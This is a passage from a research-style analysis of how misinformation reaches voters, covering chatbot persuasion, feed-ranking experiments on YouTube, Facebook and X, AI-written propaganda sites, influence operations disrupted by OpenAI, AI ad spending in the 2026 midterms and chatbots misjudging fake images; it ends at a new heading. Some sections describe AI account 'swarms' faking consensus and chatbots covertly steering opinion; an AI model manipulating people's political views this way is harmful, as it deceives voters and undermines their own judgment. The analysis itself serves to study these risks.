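The participants differed from typical voters, and especially from the people who see most fake news. Republicans made up 16% of participants, compared with 31% of registered voters in the three states, and people aged 65 and over made up 20%, compared with 29%. About 83% had voted in 2024, compared with 72% of all registrants. Fewer than one in a thousand people invited had enrolled, and all who did had agreed to use an AI assistant for months. The sample is missing people who distrust AI, and Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*,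 expects people to discount what chatbots tell them much as they already discount politicians and news outlets they dislike.

### Whether political use will grow

Political use has grown since the last presidential election. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* reports that election activity made up less than 0.5% of Claude use over 2024 and just over 1% in the weeks before the vote. The figure of more than 5% for Election Day 2026 isn't directly comparable, because it covers only the peak day rather than several weeks. But Anthropic also reports that more people used Claude during these midterms than during any earlier American election, even though midterms usually attract less interest than presidential races.

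Growth in chatbot use would let chatbots reach more people, but it would do less for stealth persuasion, which fell short mostly because a passing remark has a weak effect. The larger change would be more people asking a chatbot to help them decide how to vote. These conversations resemble the open one in the experiment more than the stealth one, since the user raises the subject and wants to hear arguments. They are also likely to happen close to the vote, before the effect has had time to fade. A reader commenting on the Free Systems analysis suggests that information may matter more when voters look for it themselves, because they tend to ask about things they are unsure of. No experiment has yet measured this with voters who chose to ask.

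## Whether feed algorithms carry misinformation to new audiences

A chatbot seldom argues about politics unless its user raises the subject, but a social media feed can show a false story to someone who never looked for one. The feed's algorithm is the software that chooses and orders the posts each person sees. If feeds often show people false stories this way, misinformation could reach well beyond the small partisan audience that tracking studies find.

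### Amplification compared with what

Algorithmic amplification is the extra exposure that ranking or recommendation gives to a piece of content compared with a stated alternative, usually a time-ordered feed, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), an audit of X, expresses amplification as a percentage. If some kind of post makes up 6% of the ranked feed and 5% of the time-ordered one, its amplification is 20%. If it makes up a smaller share of the ranked feed than of the time-ordered one, the figure is negative.

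The estimated effect of a feed algorithm on exposure to misinformation depends heavily on the feed it is compared with. Suppose 2% of the posts in a ranked feed are false. The algorithm has cut the share of false posts by a third compared with a time-ordered feed that would contain 3%, but doubled it compared with a different ranking rule that would let through only 1%.

A time-ordered feed is a skewed baseline because it favors accounts that post constantly. In 2016, the heaviest consumers of fake news on Twitter followed accounts of this kind. A time-ordered feed also shows only accounts the user follows, while X's ranked feed includes posts from strangers. A difference between the two feeds may therefore come from the wider pool of posts rather than the order in which X shows them.

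### YouTube

YouTube caused the most alarm, partly because the company says its recommendations account for 70% of viewing time. Critics described "rabbit holes", in which recommendations lead a viewer from ordinary videos to increasingly extreme ones.

To look for them, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, asked 1,181 Americans to install a browser extension that recorded which videos they watched in the second half of 2020 and which ones YouTube recommended. Only 6.1% watched anything from an extremist channel, and 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on those channels. Counting views instead of time, the figure is 1.1%. Budak and colleagues cite the same study for their figure of 6.3%, which is much too high and is close to the percentage who watched any extremist video at all. (In a sample this size 0.6%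 is about seven people, so the true figure could be several times larger.)

People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85% of views of extremist channels. About 47% of these views came directly after a visit to a page outside YouTube, compared with 41% of views of ordinary videos, so outside links were only slightly more important for extremist channels than for the rest of the site.

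Chen, Nyhan and colleagues defined a rabbit hole as following a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel without already subscribing to any channel of that type. About 1% of participants reached an extremist video this way. These visits made up 0.002% of all video views, while extremist channels had 0.51%. Up to a sixth of the people who saw any extremist video may therefore have first found one through these recommendations, which supplied about 0.4% of extremist channels' views. The one-sixth figure is rough because 1% of the sample is only a dozen people.

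The study has two important limitations. YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019 to show less borderline content, so the study's 2020 data provide little evidence about the earlier system. A person who subscribed to a channel in 2018 because of a recommendation would also appear in those data to have sought the channel out.

Viewing records also can't show what people would have watched without recommendations. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) addressed this with automated accounts that copied real people's viewing histories. Four accounts watched the same 60 videos from one person's history, which gave YouTube the same information about each account. One account then continued with the videos the person had actually watched next. The other three followed recommendations by a fixed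 rule, such as always taking the top suggestion.

The accounts that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real people had chosen. The gap was small for people with centrist histories and large for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels. In another test, accounts with far-right histories switched to moderate videos, and far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though they lasted longer on the homepage. This evidence suggests that recommendations pull heavy viewers towards the middle. But earlier recommendations probably shaped the real people's histories too, so those histories don't reflect preference alone.

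Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, reached a more worrying result with a different comparison. They trained 100,000 automated accounts on videos of a single political slant, then had them follow YouTube's recommendations. Conspiratorial, extremist and otherwise problematic channels never made up more than 2.5% of the recommendations, but over 32% of the accounts encountered at least one such channel, including 40% of the very right-wing accounts.

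Even if few recommendations are problematic, many accounts can still be shown one. If each suggestion has a 2% chance of being problematic, about a third of accounts will be shown at least one in 20 steps. But real people don't accept every suggestion, and in the browser study, people who weren't already watching problematic channels almost never followed a recommendation to one. The list of problematic channels was also broad, with categories such as "Socialist" and "ReligiousConservative", so 32% is not an estimate of exposure to misinformation.

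Budak and colleagues concluded in their review that audience demand matters more than algorithms, based partly on the browser study and the copied-histories study. Nyhan and Watts, who co-wrote the review, had each co-written one of those studies, so the review is not an independent check on the results, though the overlap is no reason to reject them.

The evidence above doesn't show whether recommendations change people's minds. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people on a site that looked like YouTube. In three of them, the site offered either a balanced set of videos or a set that favored the side of the last video by three to one. The slanted set changed what people watched but had no detectable effect on their views about gun control or the minimum wage. The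 opening video, which the researchers assigned, did affect moderates' views, which fits a familiar difference between assigned and chosen viewing. Each session lasted under half an hour, though, and Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on small, susceptible groups.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The largest experiments on real feeds took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. Academics designed them with staff at Meta, which owns both platforms, under an agreement that did not let Meta block publication.

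In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting users to a time-ordered feed for three months. These users saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Compared with the time-ordered feed, Facebook's ranking therefore cut the untrustworthy share by about 40%.

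The share of untrustworthy content in a feed can mislead when people also spend less time on the feed. Participants with the ranked feed spent 73% more time on the platform each day than the average American user, while those with the time-ordered feed spent only 37% more, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released*. The time-ordered feed therefore reduced time on the platform by about a fifth. If the number of posts people saw fell in proportion, it still raised the total amount of untrustworthy content they saw by about a third. Some participants also moved to other apps, spending 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube, so the experiment doesn't capture everything they saw.

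Guess, Malhotra and colleagues found no significant change in polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

Critics have disputed what the comparison means because Meta introduced emergency measures to limit misinformation around the election, so the ranked feed in the experiment probably contained less of it than usual. This is a serious objection to any general claim that Facebook's algorithm protects people from misinformation. But the measures may not explain the whole gap, since they would have needed to cut the untrustworthy share of the ranked feed by an average of 40% over the three months without affecting the time-ordered feed. The experiment does establish that the ranking Meta used in late 2020 showed people less of this content than a time-ordered feed would have. Meta could presumably also rank feeds to show people more of it.

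A second experiment tested whether the feed confines people to sources that agree with them. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) first measured how common such sources were. The median American user got 50.4% of their posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7% from sources on the other side, though only about 7% of what they saw was political. The researchers then pushed like-minded sources down the feeds of some of their 23,377 participants, which reduced these sources to 36.2% of what the treated group saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group.

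The treated group also saw less from sources that repeatedly post misinformation. The experiment found no effect on any of eight measures of attitude, including belief in false claims, and people became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw. It could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, but would have missed one as small as the 0.034 that Velez and colleagues found for their stealth chatbot.

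Another experiment removed reshared posts, which can show users content from people they don't follow. Resharing amplifies political news, but removing reshared posts didn't change political attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

*Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), a study led by Olivier Bergeron-Boutin of the University of California, Berkeley, is the most direct test of misinformation exposure. It appeared in July 2026 and used data on every active American adult on the two platforms. It found that exposure to sources that repeatedly publish misinformation was low and highly concentrated. Such sources made up 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw, according to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). Because the data come from the feeds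 themselves, they include headlines that people scroll past without clicking, which browser logs miss.

In the same study, the researchers cut exposure to these sources by about 70% for several months and found no measurable effect on the outcomes they had specified in advance. For the median user, that meant going from 11 posts in every thousand to about three. A change that small was unlikely to move average opinion much, whatever the posts contained.

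### X

The Meta experiments mostly show what happens when someone who is used to a ranked feed loses it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested switching in both directions in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on either X's ranked "For you" feed or its time-ordered "Following" feed. About a quarter of participants had been using the time-ordered feed before the experiment.

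Among that quarter, switching the algorithm on moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, participants were 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favorably. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were used to it. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party.

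The asymmetry seems to come partly from whom people follow. Of the users who moved to the ranked feed, 11.7% followed a conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the time-ordered feed. Because they kept following these accounts, even their time-ordered feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts. People who follow an activist they found through the algorithm will keep seeing that activist's posts after the algorithm is turned off. The null results from Meta are therefore weaker evidence that algorithms have no political effect than they first appear.

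The effect is more than three times as large as the stealth chatbot's effect on basic income over a similar period, although the two measures differ. But people who had picked the time-ordered feed may react differently from those who never changed the default, and Gauthier and colleagues can't rule out that explanation. Republicans and independents accounted for most of the shift.

The experiment measured the political slant and type of the accounts, not misinformation. Conservative posts appeared about 20% more often in the ranked feed than in the time-ordered one, and liberal posts 3% more often. Posts by political activists appeared 27% more often, and posts by news organizations 58% less often. People on the ranked feed therefore saw fewer posts from outlets whose reporting might contradict a false claim.

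X's published code suggests one way that ranking could favor dubious sources. For each post, the system predicts the probability that the user will reply, retweet, like and so on, multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. In the 2023 version, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1 and a like 0.5. In August 2026, X published new weights, which cut the reply weight to 5. The two posts below are invented, and the last column assumes that the other weights stayed the same.

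| | Chance of a reply | Chance of a retweet | Chance of a like | Score, 2023 weights | Score, reply weight of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post that starts a discussion | 1% | 2% | 5% | 0.180 | 0.095 |
| Post that gets quick reactions | 0.2% | 6% | 20% | 0.187 | 0.170 |

The second post scores higher under both sets of weights, although people are one-fifth as likely to reply to it. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, argue that this benefits misinformation. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of the engagement for those linking to low-credibility sites and 46.4% for those linking to high-credibility sites.

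Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 system and ran it on tweets from the 2024 election. Changing the weights did little to reduce the gap in exposure between the two kinds of tweet, and sometimes widened it. Holding back a tweet until the system predicted enough replies or quotes reduced the gap with no loss of engagement. The simulation suggests that X could show people less low-credibility content than it does. But because Li and Gao's alternative is another ranking rule and not a time-ordered feed, the simulation doesn't test whether X shows people more of this content than they would see without ranking.

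Outside researchers can also reorder posts on live accounts. Gauthier and colleagues describe a recent experiment in which a language model identified posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes, and a browser extension moved them up or down in users' X feeds. This changed how people felt about the opposing party, so ranking can have an effect even when the pool of posts stays the same. The posts that were moved may or may not have been false.

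### Feeds that do not depend on following

None of these experiments ran on TikTok, whose main feed is largely videos from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, or on the newer feeds of AI-generated video. The closest evidence comes from YouTube's homepage and X's ranked feed. In 2023, about half of the posts X considered showing each user came from accounts the user didn't follow.

Selective exposure can persist in such feeds even though people no longer pick their sources in advance. People still choose what to watch and what to skip, and the software learns from those choices even if they follow nobody. Haroon and colleagues' automated accounts had each watched only 100 videos, for 30 seconds at a time. For the very right-wing accounts, the first video on the homepage was also very right-wing 65.5% of the time.

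For accounts trained on centrist videos, by contrast, the first recommendation was right-wing or very right-wing 44% of the time, although nothing in their history suggested an interest in such videos. For very left-wing accounts, the figure was 16%. These figures measure slant, not accuracy, but they suggest that a recommendation feed keeps serving committed partisans what they like while also showing some partisan content to people who never asked for it.

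This second group matters most for persuasion because its members' opinions have more room to change. They are also the most likely to scroll past false videos. A false video might reach many of them for a few seconds each, and no study here measures how that affects their opinions. The amount of this exposure would also depend on how many false videos are made, and AI makes them cheaper to produce.

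A model in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) suggests that a time-ordered feed spreads users' attention more evenly across the accounts they already follow than a ranked feed does. That reduces concentration among sources but not among viewers, because a person who follows ten dubious accounts will still see all ten.

### Wider or deeper

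An algorithm could raise exposure to misinformation by showing it to people who had seen none, or by showing more of it to people who already saw a lot. The studies differ in which of these effects they can detect.

| Study | What the algorithm is compared with | Does it reach new people? | Does it add to heavy exposure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues | Nothing; traces how viewers arrived | Yes, about 1% of participants | Cannot tell |
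| YouTube, Hosseinmardi and colleagues | The user's own choices | Little sign of it | No, it reduces partisan viewing |
| YouTube, Haroon and colleagues | Accounts with other histories | Yes, if people accept every suggestion | Somewhat, on the far right |
| Facebook, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues | Time-ordered feed | Unclear; average exposure fell | Unclear; average exposure fell |
| X, Gauthier and colleagues | Time-ordered feed | Yes, for conservative activists | Not tested |

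The evidence suggests that feed algorithms modestly widen the audience for misinformation. They introduce some people to content they hadn't looked for, mostly in small amounts, but people who go on to consume a lot of it generally subscribe to, follow or visit the source directly. Heavy consumers also find substitutes. When the far-right network Parler went offline after the Capitol riot of January 2021, total consumption of fringe content did not discernibly change, as it shifted to similar sites, according to research that Budak and colleagues cite.

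The distinction between widening and deepening is less clear on X, where a few weeks of recommendations changed whom people followed. A person may first see an activist's posts through the algorithm and then choose to see them every day. Tracking studies that begin after that point will record the exposure as selective, even though the algorithm started it. If this happens often, audience demand explains less of the concentration than it appears to. The experiment on X lasted seven weeks, which was too short to show how many new followers became heavy consumers.

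## How far AI-made misinformation has travelled

Generative AI has made false content much cheaper to produce. In *Misinformation reloaded*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued that a larger supply would change little, because demand for misinformation and limited attention determine how much of it people see.

### Why more supply might change little

Producing more misinformation raises consumption only if it is scarce or if people want more of it than they can find. Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that neither is true. False stories are free, plentiful and mostly ignored, and people could easily invent them long before AI. Heavy consumers have much the same access to misinformation as other people, but they distrust institutions more and are more partisan. They also don't need new or well-made stories, because the broad narrative matters more to them than the details. Simon, Altay and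 Mercier add that conspiracy theories are easy to find online everywhere but are more popular in more corrupt countries. That comparison is only suggestive, since corrupt countries also have different media and probably more real conspiracies.

They make a similar argument about quality. Most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets, so they would never see the better-made falsehoods. AI can also improve accurate news, which people see far more often. By one estimate they cite, AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of accurate news to tip the balance. Suppose a person reads 100 accurate articles for every one to five misleading ones. If both kinds become 1% more appealing, the person reads one more accurate article but only 0.01 to 0.05 more misleading ones. The arithmetic is right, but the balance is the wrong thing to measure, because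 an extra accurate article about taxes doesn't cancel an extra false one about vaccines.

On personalization, they argue that AI can tailor a message but doesn't deliver it, and that delivery is the expensive part.

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, restated the argument after the elections of 2023 and 2024, in which nearly half the world's population could vote. They concluded that AI had mattered much less than predicted, and less than familiar factors such as politicians' willingness to lie. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, also expect AI mostly to reinforce existing patterns of exposure. They expect larger effects from groups with few resources, which can now produce more propaganda, and from governments that control AI development, which can build their preferred narratives into AI systems.

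These papers are not fully independent of one another. Simon and Altay worked on the first two, and Velez, who co-wrote the third, led the eight-week chatbot experiment. Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies with competitive media.

People can also see misinformation without wanting it. Someone who likes startling videos may well watch a false one, and far more people want entertainment than want partisan rumors. If AI makes false content more entertaining, it could reach people who have no interest in fake news.

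### The warning about AI swarms

In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) think AI will remove the limits that kept earlier influence operations small. They use "swarm" to mean thousands of AI-controlled accounts that one operator runs together. Each account has its own personality and joins conversations, whereas older networks of automated accounts repeated a script.

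Schroeder and colleagues' main example is the Russian operation on Twitter in 2016, whose posts went mostly to a small group of users. They attribute its limited reach to human labor, blunt messages and slow revision. If they are right, AI would remove the limit. But the users who saw most of the posts leaned Republican, which suggests that the audience's own choices mattered at least as much as the operation's staffing. The supersharers of 2020 also spread large amounts of fake news, though they seem to have retweeted mostly by hand.

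The warning is stronger on what Schroeder and colleagues call synthetic consensus, which the Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* names as the main danger. People partly base their opinions on what they think others believe, so a crowd of fake accounts that all agree could shift opinion even if none of them made a good argument. The supply-and-demand argument doesn't rebut this well, because the accounts wouldn't need followers and could join discussions that people already read. However, Schroeder and colleagues present swarms as imminent and don't measure the effect of any swarm.

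Another use they describe is mass harassment of a politician or journalist. The harassment only has to reach its target, so neither limited attention nor low demand would prevent it.

### More articles and more accounts

DC Weekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet, shows what AI can do for a propagandist's output. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, collected a nearly complete record of its articles before the BBC exposed it in December 2023. On September 20 of that year, the site stopped copying other outlets' articles almost word for word and began using AI to rewrite them with a slant. It went on to publish 2.4 times as many articles a day, on a wider range of topics. (Output had slumped in the two months before the switch, so the researchers compared it with the busier period before that.)

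In a survey experiment, 880 Americans read articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the site switched to using AI. Both sets increased agreement with the articles' main claims by similar amounts, and readers found the site equally credible. But the experiment had participants read the articles, and Wack and colleagues had no data on how many people visited the site.

One of the operation's most successful stories falsely claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated it on social media. The AI-written articles probably served mainly to make the site look like a real newspaper. A fake newspaper needs some of these articles, but more than doubling their number is unlikely to double the number of politicians who repeat its false stories.

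Most other operations whose audience is known reached very few people. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, bans accounts that it links to influence operations and reports what it can see of the operations' reach. It rates the operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. Category 1 means activity on one platform with little sign that real people spread the content, and Category 2 means activity on several platforms with no such sign.

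| Operation | Observed reach or engagement | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian, on the 2024 US election | Few or no likes, shares or comments on most posts | Low 2 |
| Iranian, January 2025 | 157 followers on X; fewer than ten reactions to a typical post | Low 2 |
| Iranian, 2025, on X | 150–350 views and no reactions for a typical post | 1 |
| Newstop Africa, 2025 | 172 followers on X; about 255,000 views on YouTube | 3 in October 2024 |

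The first row comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* and the others from later OpenAI reports. View counts can be a poor measure of how far content spread. Newstop Africa's channel, which featured an AI newsreader, averaged 5,100 views per video, but OpenAI (2025) found no evidence that anyone had reshared the videos or that the media had cited them. For the operation in the third row, OpenAI (2025) also found no case of real users passing the comments on to a larger audience.

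These reports probably understate what AI-assisted propaganda can achieve. OpenAI can catch only operations that use its models, and a skilled group could run a freely downloadable model instead. The operations it catches may also be the careless ones. Still, several groups with access to a leading chatbot failed to attract an audience, as one would expect from the supply-and-demand argument.

### AI images and video on X

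AI-made content attracts attention on X. Two research teams studied it through Community Notes, where users write corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's corrections.

Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, examined 82,076 posts from January 2023 to January 2025 that had received a correction rated helpful. Of these, 7.3% had a correction describing the content as AI-generated. These posts were more entertaining than other misleading posts and more likely to go viral, though they tended to come from smaller accounts.

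In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) matched over 150,000 notes, written up to January 2026, to posts with images or video. They sorted the posts into AI-generated material, edited material, and genuine material with a false caption. They called a post viral if its retweets, likes and replies put it in the top 1% for that month. They then divided each category's share of viral posts by its share of all posts in the data, so a ratio above 1 means posts in that category go viral more often than average.

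| Type of misleading content | Share of image posts | Viral ratio, images | Share of video posts | Viral ratio, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, with a false caption | 60.2% | 0.91 | 75.6% | 0.97 |
| Edited | 23.3% | 1.02 | 9.3% | 1.13 |
| AI-generated | 16.3% | 1.56 | 12.8% | 1.25 |

Multiplying the shares by the ratios gives a rough breakdown of the viral posts. Among images, about a quarter were AI-generated and about 55% were genuine but falsely captioned. Among videos, the figures were about 16% and 73%. Reusing genuine material, the simplest method, still produces most of the viral misinformation in these data. This supports Simon, Altay and Mercier's claim that fact-checkers struggle more with crude manipulation than with deepfakes. But AI's share is growing, and Chrysidis and colleagues found that the volume of AI-generated content often jumped when companies released new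 image or video tools.

"Viral" here refers to engagement, not exposure. AI-generated posts drew mostly likes, while falsely captioned posts drew relatively more replies and retweets. A like may mean someone believed the post, found it funny or admired the picture. The comparison also leaves out fakes that nobody identified, which may be the most convincing.

Neither study measured whether anyone changed their mind. Drolsbach and colleagues had a language model rate how believable and how harmful each post was, and AI-generated posts scored lower on both. Three human coders compared a sample of posts in pairs and mostly agreed with the model. Posts with lower ratings could still do harm if many people see them. On Facebook, widely seen vaccine stories did more damage than stories that were more persuasive but rarely seen.

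AI-generated misinformation may reach people beyond the usual consumers of fake news. A viral post from a small account must have reached many people who don't follow that account, through retweets or X's ranked feed. But Drolsbach and colleagues, who could estimate the poster's politics for about a third of all posts in their data, found that people posting AI-generated misinformation were more partisan than people who posted other misleading content, and more likely to follow public figures with poor fact-checking records. If their posts spread mainly through like-minded users, the extra viewers would have seen similar material anyway, but neither study identified the viewers.

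The 112 items in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* were viewed tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026, or roughly one view per UK resident if spread evenly. Nearly two-thirds of the items concerned politics, and many showed politicians announcing policies that did not exist. The items came from the work of one fact-checking charity, Full Fact, so the total is incomplete. It may also include content that wasn't made with AI, since the fact-checkers identified AI use with certainty or near certainty in only 46 cases.

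### Paid advertising

Paid advertising can reach people who didn't choose to see it, and campaigns in the 2026 American midterms used it to spread AI-made content on a large scale for the first time. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a count by the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising. The project found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI, with $137 million spent on them by October 11. It had found less than $50,000 of such spending in the 2024 campaigns. A later count, which Nieman Lab reported in November 2026, put the midterm total at $187 million.

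At a hypothetical price of $20 per thousand views, $187 million would buy about 9.4 billion views, or roughly 35 for every American adult. Campaigns concentrate their advertising on competitive races, so voters in those races would see far more than 35 and many others would see none.

Only some of the ads contain misinformation, so the $187 million is an upper limit on spending for AI-made misinformation in this count, and the true figure could be much lower. Some ads use AI to replace stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake, while others invent events. An ad for Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for a Senate seat in Texas, showed an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a made-up speech about God and gender. More than 70% of the videos in the October count carried no notice that they used AI.

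The spending also supports the argument that reaching people costs more than making the content. The October figures average about $620,000 per video. AI can make a video for a tiny fraction of that, so nearly all the money presumably went on getting the videos seen. Cheaper production would therefore help campaigns little, because those that can pay to distribute videos could already afford to make them, and the rest would struggle to get theirs seen.

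Field experiments suggest that advertising changes few votes. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 such experiments, which estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on voters' choices in American general elections. The researchers behind that analysis ran nine more experiments, which also averaged zero. Another team removed political ads from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout or opinions of the candidates. An eight-month campaign aimed at 2 million persuadable voters had small effects on turnout.

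Those experiments tested ordinary advertising. A fabricated scene might persuade more people, or it might annoy them, and no experiment has yet measured the effect of the 2026 ads. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Fortune that viewers who recognize an ad as AI-made may still absorb its false claims. He also worries that others may stop believing anything, which might not show up in vote shares.

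The lack of visible AI effects in 2024 is weak evidence about 2026, because campaigns spent so little on AI-made ads. The main reason to expect small effects in 2026 is therefore the research on ordinary advertising.

### Stories in legitimate outlets

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, a report from October 2026, covers two operations that sought other people's audiences instead of building their own.

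In the first, Iranian operators posed as seven invented journalists and offered articles about the war between the United States and Iran to small and midsize publications. They placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. If a hypothetical 5% of them saw a post linking to one of the articles, that would be about 100,000 people, several hundred times the audience of a typical post in OpenAI's 2025 Iranian case. Follower counts measure potential exposure at best. The bylines were false, but the articles may have mixed opinion and accurate reporting with falsehoods.

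The operation also made a crude attempt at something like synthetic consensus. Its operators generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, but OpenAI found that these comments drew relatively few views, likes or replies.

Getting articles past editors was much slower than publishing them on a site the operators controlled, because AI speeds up writing but doesn't make editors accept more articles. DC Weekly published 22,889 articles in eight months of 2023, about 94 a day. The Iranian operation took 15 months to place about as many articles as DC Weekly published in a day.

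Legitimate outlets may be more likely to accept misinformation when AI improves the writing. Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher who co-wrote the DC Weekly study, told NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that AI helped the Iranians write convincingly enough for such outlets to publish their articles, which would have been much harder for a similar operation a few years ago. This matches Nyhan, Pan and colleagues' expectation that AI will help less capable groups most.

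The readers were unrepresentative of the public. The outlets included the Middle East Monitor, based in Britain, and the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site, where anyone can post without prior review. People who choose such outlets may already be critical of American policy in the Middle East. Iranian propaganda would not seem out of place in these outlets, though the readers had not chosen to read it.

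The second operation was Russian and aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. According to NPR, operatives tricked some schools in Peru into organizing activities featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews around the time of the Second World War. A Polish news report on one of these activities prompted a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to propose an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. OpenAI considered this the widest-reaching influence operation it had found because a politician had responded to it.

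AI had little to do with that success. The operatives used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and AI-generated fakes were a small part of their work. In some reports, they took credit for events they had not caused. Operatives have reasons to exaggerate their influence, so their own accounts are poor evidence of how many people they reached.

### False claims in chatbots' answers

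Chatbots can spread false claims without anyone running an influence operation. Simon, Altay and Mercier set this possibility aside in 2023 because they saw no clear way for honest users' mistakes to spread widely. Schroeder and colleagues describe a deliberate version, in which propagandists fill the web with fabricated discussion that developers later use to train new models.

The evidence so far on well-known election falsehoods is reassuring. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests that the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, ran between February and August 2026. The researchers gave six chatbots false claims about voting machines, mass fraud and noncitizen voting, based on the profiles and posts of people who deny election results. None of the chatbots endorsed the claims, even when pressed, but they did make smaller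 mistakes. Claude correctly explained why bribing one election worker could not rig an election, but wrongly added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present. The tests covered popular falsehoods, which developers have had years to prepare for, and a chatbot may do worse on an obscure local rumor.

The results for images were much worse. Every tool the researchers tried produced convincing fakes, including a memo on official-looking letterhead that reported millions of ineligible voters. When the researchers showed chatbots the fakes and asked whether they were real, most of the chatbots answered wrongly, even about images they had made themselves. The chatbots failed again in a later test, after a California law had begun requiring companies to offer free public tools for detecting AI-made media. By October, ChatGPT was responding to prompts about election fraud with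 cartoons, but Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images.

An easily made fake adds to the supply of misinformation but still needs an audience. A chatbot's wrong verdict on whether a picture is real can do harm without adding exposure. The person asking has already seen the picture and has some doubt, so the answer can decide whether they accept it. In Zaller's terms, the chatbot affects acceptance of a message the person has already received.

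Such errors can also spread beyond one user. Chrysidis and colleagues found that people who write Community Notes on X increasingly cite chatbots' analyses as evidence. They also found that image detectors and general-purpose AI models became less accurate over time as image generators improved. A mistaken analysis could therefore appear in a correction that many people read, although other users rate each correction before X displays it.

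It is unclear how many people this affects. Users rarely raise politics with chatbots, and no source gives the number who ask about pictures. The Brennan Center also did not test whether the wrong answers changed anyone's opinion.

### Which routes get past selective exposure

Selective exposure limits a message's audience only when the audience chooses whether to see it. The routes differ mainly in who makes that choice.

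| Route | Who decides whether people see it | Does it get past selective exposure? |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written sites and fake accounts | Mostly the reader | Rarely |
| AI images and video on X | The reader, other users and X's ranking | Partly |
| Paid advertising | The advertiser | Yes |
| Stories in legitimate outlets | An editor, and the reader who chose the outlet | Partly |
| Chatbot answers | The user who asks | No, but a wrong answer can reach people who are unsure |

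The most reliable ways to get past selective exposure depend on something AI doesn't supply, such as an advertising budget or an editor's approval. A wealthy campaign can buy a broad audience for a fabricated video, and a patient operation can reach a smaller one by getting a story into a newspaper. AI lowers the cost of both, but most of the cost of reaching voters remains.

Viral images and videos are the exception, because a small account can reach strangers without paying anyone. The supply of misinformation seems most likely to matter here, since each additional post is another chance to go viral. But the time people spend looking at their feeds limits how many posts can go viral. If AI-made posts mostly replace falsely captioned photographs, people will see different misinformation but not more of it. To settle this, researchers would need to know how many misleading posts each person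 saw before and after AI tools spread, which they can't learn from engagement counts.

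## Risk estimates recalculated with concentrated exposure

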